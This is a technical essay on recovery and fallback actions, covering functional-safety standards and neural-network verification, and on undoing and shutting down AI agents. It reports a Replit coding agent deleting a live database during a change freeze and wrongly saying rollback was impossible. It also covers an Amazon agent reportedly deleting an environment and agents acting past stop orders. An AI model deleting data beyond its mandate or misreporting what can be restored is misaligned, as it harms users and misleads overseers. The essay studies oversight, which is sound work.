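| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 million |

Road vehicles have their own safety standards, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem for the lorry. The F-16's ground-collision system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in flight tests. If all of them succeeded, the tests imply a failure rate below about 1 in 530.

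Real activations are often not independent. The Wuhan stoppage, for example, involved at least 100 robotaxis but was closer to one trial than to 100. If 30,000 activations came from 300 such events, and the cars in each event always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 3/300, or 1 in 100.

Software updates also make it harder to collect enough activations. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would have 1,000 activations a month and reach 30,000 in two and a half years. If the company retrains its chooser every month, no version collects more than 1,000 activations, and the bound for each version never falls below 3 in 1,000. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, warns that software or hardware upgrades can invalidate field data. A fixed recovery can stay the same through many updates to the driving software, so its record can keep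 growing. But that record loses some value if the new driving software triggers the recovery in different situations.

### What simulation and fault injection add

A simulator can produce 30,000 activations without any road driving, but these test only the causes of failure that it reproduces. The failure rate p is the sum of p_s, from causes that the simulator reproduces, and p_u, from causes that it leaves out. A million faultless simulated activations bound p_s at 3 in a million but put no limit on p_u. If the only evidence about p_u is 3,000 faultless activations on the road, the bound on p is still about 1 in 1,000, however long the simulator runs. To lower that bound, the team has to show that the simulator reproduces more of the real causes.

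The main international guidance on how to do this is a technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, which Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. It asks engineers to establish four things about a simulator:

- It suits the system under test.
- It can reveal the relevant faults.
- Its code and data are sound.
- Its results match measurements from the real world.

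According to TR 5469, engineers need not validate simulated sensors against low light if the system never operates at night. This is reasonable for normal driving but risky for a fallback, which may start because the lorry has left the conditions its designers planned for. If a lorry certified for daylight gets stuck in traffic until dusk, its recovery has to work in low light. A simulator for testing a fallback therefore has to cover more conditions than one for testing normal driving.

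Engineers can also cause faults on purpose on a test track, for example by covering the camera or cutting a power supply. This reduces the miles they must drive to encounter each fault, but not the number of trials they need. At five minutes each, 30,000 braking tests take 2,500 hours, or about 100 days of round-the-clock testing.

The measured failure rate depends on the mix of faults in the test, as it does in tests for common-cause failure. Suppose that 99% of real activations follow a blocked camera, which the recovery always handles, and 1% follow a power fault, after which it fails one time in five. The true failure rate is then 1 in 500. A test with only blocked cameras would show no failures, while one with equal numbers of both faults would give an estimate of about 1 in 10.

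TR 5469 also describes altering individual weights inside a neural network to imitate hardware errors, and cites research in which deep networks were fairly resistant to them. Such a test can show that a stray memory error is unlikely to change the network's choice of recovery action, but not that the choice was right.

### Proving things about a neural network

A proof can cover every state in a region, including states that no test would reach. For neural networks, the best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in tables totaling more than two gigabytes. Researchers then compressed an early version of these tables into 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

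Each network has five inputs and 300 internal units. A unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we fix which units output zero, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But 300 units can form 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so nobody can check them one by one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these combinations by treating a unit's two cases separately only when its software cannot settle the question otherwise. For most of the networks, the paper proves that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. It also reports an input for which one network broke a required rule.

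These proofs cover one advisory at a time, but a collision depends on a whole series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed that full loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions:

1. They divided the possible positions, headings and speeds into small cells and marked those in which the two aircraft are too close.
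2. They calculated which earlier cells could lead to a marked cell if the drone followed the networks' advice.
3. They repeated this to see whether the chain reached back to a point at which an encounter could begin.
4. When it did, they made the cells smaller, until they either had a proof of safety or found a real collision.

They found encounters in which the original networks steered the drone into a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an instant response to each advisory and an intruder that flew in a straight line. The result applies to networks made from an early prototype, not to the ACAS Xu system in service. Still, it shows that proofs about single decisions are not enough for a recovery, which has to work from start to finish. Mehmood and colleagues used networks of this type in their F-16 simulations, and a runtime check on each complete plan kept the aircraft apart.

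As of 2026, the size of network that engineers can verify depends mostly on what they want to prove. Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, but the proofs cover wide ranges of its inputs. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters since 2022. The task is to show that small changes to a few pixels of a particular image do not change the classifier's answer, which is a much weaker property than avoiding every collision.

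A chooser that takes a dozen numbers as input, such as speed, clear distance and the state of each sensor, could be small enough for the ACAS Xu approach. A vision-language model that looks for a safe shoulder is harder to verify, both because it is larger and because proving that it never picks an occupied shoulder requires a mathematical definition of the set of all camera images that show one.

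### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Conventional fallback software is easier to prove correct than a learned model, but the proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because a separate program checks every step of each proof.

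This strengthens the case for fixed actions and verified menus, whose safety depends on a small amount of conventional code. It also helps with generated recovery, whose runtime check is conventional software that critics consider too complex to trust. A learned model can therefore make a fallback safer without helping to run it.

However, the proofs cover only a limited kind of property. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A brake controller with the same guarantee could still brake too late. Engineers would also have to prove that it starts braking at the right distance, and no proof about software can establish how well the lorry grips a wet road.

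### IEC 61508 on artificial intelligence

The best-known rule on learned recovery is one line in a table in IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508. The table lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" among the techniques designers might use (IEC, 1997). It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "NR" ("not recommended") at SIL 2 to 4. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports the same grading in the 2010 edition.

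Designers may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but they should explain why during safety planning and agree this with the assessor, who independently reviews the system's safety. Lundteigen reads the standard more strictly and writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. She points out that it also calls for software to have a correct specification, no built-in design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour. All of these are hard to achieve with a trained network. An assessor might well refuse a learned recovery on those grounds, but the "not recommended" entry leaves the decision to the designers and the assessor.

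The entry was also probably not written with a learned model choosing the recovery in mind. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a system that forecasts and corrects faults "in a very flexible way", using rules that might come directly from the specification. It cites works from 1986 and 1989, one on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people.

The same table recommends *recovery blocks* at every level. The program runs its main routine and tests the result. If the test fails, it undoes the routine's effects and tries the next alternative in a fixed order. IEC 61508 has therefore long accepted a set of recoveries with a written rule for choosing among them, but it discourages using AI to make that choice above SIL 1.

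A new edition of the standard is close. Voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still lists the project as in development. TR 5469 said in 2024 that the entry on AI was under review, but IEC's list of significant changes to the software part doesn't mention that entry. IEC's changes to the general part include a clarification of scope that refers to AI by "software technology class". A draft published by BSI applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with a separate ISO/IEC specification, TS 22440.

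### How ISO and IEC classify AI

These classes come from TR 5469, which sorts AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. For class II, engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For class III, no suitable methods were known in 2024.

TR 5469 also considers what the AI does. The three usage levels that matter most here are:

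- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make automated decisions.
- **C:** the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI has no effect on the safety function, because the designers have separated it and controlled its behaviour.

Under TR 5469, a neural network that chooses the recovery action would normally be at level A1, and deep-learning models are more likely to be in class II or III than in class I. TR 5469 allows class II technology at A1 if the technology meets an appropriate set of requirements. It offers no approved route for class III technology at any level except D.

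A verified menu may provide that route. If the filter and the certified actions meet the whole safety target by themselves, the chooser affects only cost, and a designer could argue that it belongs at level D. The argument fails if safety depends on the chooser detecting a hazard that the certified regions leave out, such as the burning roof in Ganai and colleagues' example, because the chooser then affects safety too.

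Very simple learned models get easier treatment, because TR 5469 allows engineers to treat a model as class I if they can analyse and verify what it has learned. Lazarus and colleagues trained a parachute trigger that adds up nine weighted quantities. It might qualify, and so might a model of the same form that chooses the recovery action.

TR 5469 describes a backup designed with "non-AI" techniques, such as a simpler controller or switching off the power, as only one of several possible designs. It also allows a monitor to use AI, provided that designers consider how independent the monitor is of the system it checks. It permits a learned model to choose the recovery in principle, but it is guidance, not approval.

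TS 22440, which is meant to supply firmer requirements, is unfinished. Comments on a draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications. A planned amendment to Europe's railway software standard, described in *Railway Applications*, would add examples of where AI could be useful, but only in areas that are not critical to safety.

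### Aviation

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, describes an architecture close to Simplex. It requires assurance of the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, but not full assurance of the complex function that normally controls the aircraft. The standard allows several recovery functions, and therefore a choice between them. It does not treat a learned model that makes this choice as a special case, but a model that could pick the wrong recovery would be among the parts that need assurance.

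The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, in which developers check and document the data, the training, the finished model and the software that runs it. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models that stop learning before they enter service. It doesn't cover systems that act without human oversight, so it neither accepts nor forbids a learned recovery that would have to save an aircraft while its pilot was unconscious.

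Grosvenor and colleagues argue that aviation and space guidance agree on a basic pattern in which a learned component has an independently designed monitor, hard limits on what it can do, and a person supervising it. They built a system on this pattern, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that their sources do not form a single certification regime. Some are concept papers and roadmaps, and a joint process standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE is still in development.

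### Road vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, originally came close to prescribing a single recovery action. The car had to slow down inside its lane and aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, the lorry would need 83 metres to stop from 25 m/s, including the brake delay, instead of 67.5 metres. A later amendment allowed lane changes during the manoeuvre.

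The broader UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, instead requires manufacturers to make a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also pass audits and tests and report on how their vehicles perform in service. The regulation is largely technology-neutral, so it permits a choice of stops but does not specify whether a learned model may make that choice. A manufacturer that uses a learned model for this must justify it in the safety case, where the 3/n bound and the limits of simulation apply.

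China announced its first mandatory standard for automated driving systems on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Beijing Review's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at levels 3 and 4, and manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. The government's announcement does not mention how a vehicle should choose its recovery action. The June draft's requirement on lost connections would rule out a fallback that needs the cloud, but it would not rule out using a learned model on board the vehicle to choose the recovery action.

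### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system and its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't specify what a backup should do or whether it may use AI, so it doesn't rule out a learned recovery.

Article 15 also has little direct effect on most of the machines discussed so far. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws, although the EU must take requirements such as those in Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article does apply directly to some other systems, such as AI safety components used in managing road traffic or electricity supply. For these systems, Article 14 also requires that a person be able to halt the AI in a safe state, where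 appropriate and proportionate, which would be hard to arrange if the system has no safe way to stop.

### What would justify changing the rules

None of these texts forbids a learned choice of recovery outright, and none explains in detail how to get one approved. The strongest reason to relax the "not recommended" entry for choosers would be evidence that safety does not depend on them. Engineers could test this by replacing the chooser with one that always picks the most harmful action the filter allows. If the system still meets its safety target in validated simulations and track tests, no learned chooser could make it miss that target in those conditions. The evidence would stay valid after retraining because it doesn't depend on a particular model. Standards could then treat the chooser as outside the safety function, at any SIL.

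If the system fails this test, its safety depends on the learned model, so the model needs its own record. The company would have to stop retraining the model, or show that an update had not changed its choices in the situations that matter. It would also need at least the number of independent, faultless activations in the table for the level it claims. SIL 1 is a sensible place to start, since IEC 61508 does not advise against AI at that level. After 299 faultless activations, the record would support a case for SIL 2. However, one failure in 30,000 activations would raise the bound on the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

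When a planner generates the recovery action, regulators should ask for evidence about the runtime check rather than the planner. That evidence would include a machine-checked proof of the check's code and measurements of how far the real machine's behavior differs from the model the check uses. Easier proofs help with the code, but the measurements still require physical tests, including tests with worn brakes and on wet roads.

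A learned recovery for a machine with no safe stop needs a different standard of evidence, because the alternative may fail often. If a simple response such as damping fails in 50% of trials and the learned one in 10%, about 20 trials of each would usually be enough to show the difference. That would justify using the learned recovery instead of the simple one, but it would not show that the machine is safe enough to work near people.

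## Undoing an AI agent's actions

AI agents that work on files, databases and accounts have recovery actions that vehicles and robots lack. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder can often restore it, whereas a lorry cannot undo a collision.

There are three ways to undo an agent's actions. *Restoring internal state* rolls the agent's memory and working files back to a saved checkpoint. *Reversing a half-finished workflow* cancels the completed steps one by one, as when an agent cancels a hotel room because it could not book the flight. *Offsetting a released effect* uses a compensating action, such as a refund. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes a theory that grades actions similarly, as idempotent (repeating them changes nothing further), reversible, compensable or irreversible.

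### A payment just before a crash

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob:

1. The software that runs the agent saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent crashes before it finishes the task.
4. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it makes up a new reference number and pays again.

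The agent sent Bob $1,000 instead of $500, although the restore worked as designed. The restore returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but had no effect on the bank. If the extra transfer is still pending, the agent may be able to reverse it by canceling it. Once Bob has the money, the agent can only offset the error, for example by asking him for a refund or deducting $500 from his next payment.

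Banks and other online services prevent double payments with an *idempotency key*, a unique reference that the sender attaches to a request. The service ignores a second request with the same key. An ordinary program sends the same key when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may generate a new key. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They also found reports of unwanted repeat actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that a tool acts exactly once.

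A simple remedy is to have ordinary code calculate the key from the task, the recipient and the amount. The retry then carries the same key unless the model changes one of those details. The method fails when the agent owes Bob two separate payments of $500 within one task, because the bank would ignore the second.

The agent could also ask the bank whether the payment went through. If it cannot, it has to guess. Let q be the probability that the first payment succeeded, D the cost of paying twice and L the cost of not paying at all. Retrying is worthwhile only if

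qD < (1 − q)L

If a double payment costs $500 and a missed one costs a $50 late fee, the agent should retry only if the probability that the first payment went through is below 50/550, or about 9%. A written rule can make this calculation, so the choice does not require a learned model.

### Before, during or after the change

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from faults of this kind. It ran each task twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without, to separate failed recoveries from tasks the agent could not do anyway.

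In the main study, two small open-weight models attempted 12 workflows, and the fault was a lost confirmation like the one in the payment example. The agents succeeded in 84% of undisturbed runs. When the fault occurred, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they had completed without it. Simply retrying caused a duplicate action in 53% of trials. Adding idempotency keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. For a wire transfer, where the service supported them, the keys raised recovery from 65% to 100%.

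Sah and colleagues then repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models recovered in 21% of cases by retrying alone and in 33% with keys. When the team made every service honour the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Changing the services therefore helped far more than changing the models.

The timing of the fault also mattered. The table gives the commercial models' recovery rates on four workflows that change several things in sequence.

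| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local journal of actions | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the outcome, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If nothing has changed yet, a retry is safe and more elaborate methods add nothing. If the change is complete, the agent mainly needs to find that out. Recovery is much harder when the change is half finished. Checking the state before retrying always rescued one of the four workflows but never rescued the other three. In one of those three, a leftover lock file blocked the retry, and the method had no step for removing it. An agent in this position needs a way to repair the state as well as information about it.

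The team added the checking method after the main study, so the results for that method are more tentative. They did not test checkpoints or compensating actions across the benchmark, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

### Checkpoints chosen by the agent

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back and how far. The software saves a checkpoint of the agent's memory and working files every time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it reads a list of checkpoints, picks one and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and memory from that checkpoint and adds the note, so the agent can try a different approach.

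They tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. The agent completed 62.2% without rewinding and 87.8% with it. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a more direct test of recovery, the team took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from the same point with and without rewinding. The agent rescued 15 with rewinding and four without.

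Removing parts of the system showed how much each contributed:

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 82 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72 |
| Files restored, but not the agent's memory | 54 |
| No rewinding | 51 |
| Files and memory restored, but no note | 42 |
| Memory restored, but not the files | 36 |

A partial undo can be worse than no undo. An agent returned to an earlier state without a record of its mistake may repeat it. If the undo leaves the agent's memory inconsistent with its files, the agent works from false information.

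*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar limit in a study of 95 failed runs. Errors typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and many became visible only much later. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

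In 72% of the runs, the agents' records contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents rarely acted on it. No response in any of the 95 runs completely removed the error. A language model made these judgements using a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked its labels against human ones. The sample contains no damage to outside systems, so it cannot show how often such damage would cause a checkpoint to fail.

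AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. If the agent rewinds to a point before the payment to Bob, it may have a note that the money has gone, but nothing prevents it from paying again. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote environments. This helps with a remote database that the operator controls, but not with money in someone else's bank account.

An agent that made a mistake may be a poor judge of when to undo its actions. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can only request a rollback. A separate model reviews the run and decides whether to grant the request, and it also steps in at intervals without one. Another model call selects the latest checkpoint that would remove the problem, to save as much good work as possible. The system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. The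 reviewer is also a language model, so it may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

### Compensating actions written in advance

Engineers have long used *sagas*, a database technique from 1987, to undo half-finished workflows. Each step Tᵢ has a compensating action Cᵢ. If T₄ fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. Its example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight, then replans the affected part. The cancellations may carry fees, so the traveller may not get all the money back.

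In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. The recovery is therefore fixed before anything goes wrong, as in a classical fallback, but a learned model designed it and nobody has proved that it works. An operator could at least read the list beforehand and test each cancellation. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. Sah and colleagues include this type of fault in their classification but have not tested it.

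Chang and Geng's experiments provide little evidence about whether the compensations work. They gave language models four planning puzzles about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, none involving a real booking, and compared the resulting schedules without reporting success rates. But the results illustrate the value of a permanent log. When a traffic jam disrupted the wedding plans at 1 p.m., the model DeepSeek R1 sent a driver from the venue to the airport, although the driver had already reached the airport at 12:40. SagaLLM stores a record of completed actions outside the model, so a new plan cannot change it.

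### A recorded log and a severity rule

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services. A language model proposes the repair, but a rule decides whether it stays. The rule uses a severity score:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair proceeds as follows:

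1. The system records the starting state and prevents other agents from making changes.
2. The model carries out a plan of up to 20 commands, and the software adds each change to a stack.
3. If the severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, an undo agent works back through the stack, latest change first, and restores each recorded state. The model can then try another plan.

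If a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, the changes stay because 9 is below 12. If a bad software update raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, the undo agent returns it to 15. By induction, the severity after each completed or undone repair is never higher than when the system first detected the fault.

The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore blocks actions with no undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. STRATUS would have to block the payment to Bob. The undo agent follows the log mechanically, but Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to reverse.

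The guarantee also covers only the beginning and end of each repair, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 while the bad update was in place. The score reflects only the problems it counts, so a repair that silenced an alert by deleting data could lower the score and remain in place.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the best other agent. It solved two when limited to one attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt. This is good evidence for undoing before retrying, though from a small test. The result on a second benchmark, where STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, is less convincing because in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that vanished after a restart, which many real faults would not do.

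### Showing the undo before approval

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, checks for an undo path before the agent acts. People write down in advance which actions reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent proposes an action, the software searches these rules for a recovery path and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score 1, and an irreversible action scores 0. A compensating action scores

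w(1 − loss)

where w is the author's confidence in the rule and the loss reflects what the compensation fails to recover. The whole path gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the action if this is below 0.80. If w is 0.95, a refund with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and fails.

An operator can see why POLAR blocked an action, but its test results are mixed. Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, while a simplified system based on SagaLLM's compensating actions improved it in seven. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

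The gains may not come from the recovery paths. For one model on the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, about as much as the full system, which improved it by 0.080. The team never carried out the recovery paths, so the experiment does not show that they work.

### Who picks the recovery, and how often anyone tests it

These systems divide the work between models, rules and logs in different ways.

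| System | What picks the recovery | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues: AgentRewind | The agent's own model picks a checkpoint | Recorded snapshots |
| Yu and colleagues | A model reviewer decides when, and a model selector decides where | Recorded snapshots |
| Chang and Geng: SagaLLM | A model writes the compensating actions in advance | The compensating actions, in reverse order |
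| Chen and colleagues: STRATUS | A severity rule decides whether to undo | A recorded stack of changes |
| Kang and colleagues: POLAR | Hand-written rules find a path | Nothing, because POLAR only approves or blocks |

AgentRewind and STRATUS have the strongest results, and both restore recorded states instead of having a model invent a repair. But their tests used different tasks and models, so the results cannot show whether a model or a rule is better at deciding when to restore an earlier state.

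Few other systems offer any evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 had any mechanism for rolling back decisions that the stored information had affected, while 269 dealt with retrieving information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it required. The survey does not cover every relevant work, but many of its searches targeted rollback and related topics, so the true share of works with a rollback mechanism may be lower than the 6% it found.

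Evidence from everyday use is also limited. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud research, every report of cloud-repair agents in production comes from the operator that built the agent. One of those systems, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year.

A log can also fail along with the agent. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* examines a system that keeps its recovery records in the same process as the agent. When the researchers introduced a fault, that system lost every affected session. Storing the log in a separate process or on another machine would reduce the risk of this common-cause failure.

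### Replit, Kiro and Knight Capital

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin wrote on X that this happened during a freeze on changes, and that the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable on X and said that the company had backups and was separating test databases from live ones. Because an agent can be wrong about what can be restored, an operator should check the backup system instead of relying on the agent's report.

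The second case is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely misconfigured access permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

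Both accounts could be partly right, since an agent chooses its actions from those its permissions allow. A rule like STRATUS's, which blocks any deletion that can't be undone, would protect against an error in either the permissions or the agent's choice.

People can also undo the wrong change. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), incoming orders activated an obsolete function on that server, which began sending out large numbers of unintended trades. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still had the obsolete function, so new orders activated it there. Knight lost more than $460 million in about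 45 minutes of trading.

Knight's staff returned the software to an earlier version, but the incoming orders were still in the new format. An earlier state therefore belongs in the recovery set only if it is safe under present conditions. A severity rule that counted unintended trades might have shown within minutes that the rollback had made matters worse, and the new software could then have been reinstalled from a log. Neither the rule nor the log could have undone the completed trades, which Knight had to offset by selling or buying back the shares.

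### Comparing logs, rules and models on the same failures

To settle how to choose an undo action, researchers would need to start from the same failures and vary only how the action is chosen. They could save a copy of each failed system, including simulated banks and other outside services, and run three versions from it with the same undo actions available. The first would always restore the last checkpoint from the log, the second would follow a written rule such as STRATUS's severity test, and the third would let a model choose.

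For each failure, the researchers should record:

- whether the recovery repaired the original damage;
- any damage it added, such as duplicate payments, lost work or new outages;
- how long it took and what it cost.

The failures should cover all three forms of undo and include faults before, during and after a change. Some should resemble Knight Capital's, where the earlier state was unsafe, and in others the best choice should be to do nothing or call a person. Sah and colleagues' paired runs come closest to this design, but they compare retry methods rather than ways of choosing the recovery action.

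If a rule repaired 60% of failures and a model repaired 75%, a study would need about 150 failures per method to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. The failures must be distinct, because repeating 12 workflows 20 times does not produce 240 independent tests. Showing that a recovery adds damage in fewer than 1% of cases would take about 300 failures with no added damage. A large cloud operator could collect data on that many failures fastest, as Microsoft did for Narya, its system for responding to failing machines.

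If the log or the rule repairs as many failures as the model and does no more damage, operators should prefer it, because they can inspect it in advance. If the model repairs more but also does more damage, operators could let it choose among reversible actions and leave payments to a rule.

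## Who decides how an AI agent shuts down

Sometimes an operator has to stop an AI agent before anyone can repair what it did. An immediate stop can leave a job half finished. An orderly wind-down avoids that, but it may depend on information that only the agent has, and it gives the agent more time to act.

Suppose an agent is copying 12 million customer records from an old database table to a new one. It copies a batch of 10,000 every two seconds, so the whole job takes 40 minutes. It has set a lock, an entry in a separate table that keeps other programs from changing records during the copy. It has also skipped 300 records with unreadable dates and listed them in a temporary file to repair at the end. Nobody else knows about this file. After 24 minutes, with 7.2 million records copied and the next batch half done, an operator orders the agent to stop.

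### Three ways to stop the migration

The simplest design revokes the agent's credentials and ends its process at once. A database normally discards a half-written batch when the connection closes, but the lock stays in its table, so no customer can change an address until someone removes the lock. Anyone who later resumes the job from the next batch will skip the 300 customers in the discarded one.

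Revoking credentials may not stop everything either. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has already put a message in a queue. The operator's software confirms the cancellation, revokes the credentials and detects that the process has exited, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on it. In MCP and A2A, two standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, cancellation is a request, so it doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

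Zhu and Wang propose that each outside service refuse any action that relies on the withdrawn permission. In their tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in three runs without this refusal, but not in the two runs with it. Their protocol reports "indeterminate" when evidence is missing and never treats a timeout as success. A confirmed stop still leaves the migration only partly complete.

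The stop functions built into agent software have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested pausing, cancelling and timeouts in six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them can pause to ask a person to approve an action, but in all five a parallel action could go ahead during the pause, even if the person then said no. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so this did not happen. Khan's fix is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked all the measured failures and added about a millisecond per change, but it cannot stop an action that takes another route.

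The second design prepares the wind-down in advance, as OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* suggested in 2023. In its example, someone stops an agent after it has sent two invitations to a five-person meeting. A prewritten script would then tell the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

For the migration, engineers could prepare one procedure to discard the current batch and release the lock, one to finish the batch and release the lock, and one to return every program to the old table. Separate software would carry out the chosen procedure with its own credentials, so the operator could revoke the agent's credentials first. Engineers can test these procedures like any other fixed action, but none of them would deal with a temporary file the engineers didn't know about. OpenAI expected such procedures to become harder to maintain as agents' tasks grew more complex,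 and thought some might need a second AI agent to carry them out.

In the third design, the agent chooses its own shutdown steps. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands, gives the agent 30 seconds and then ends the process. In that time the agent could finish the batch, release the lock and leave a note about the 300 records. With its usual permissions, it could also copy 15 more batches or delete the old table with a single command. The harness therefore has to limit the agent's permissions as well as its time, for example by allowing it only to finish the current batch, release its own lock and write a note.

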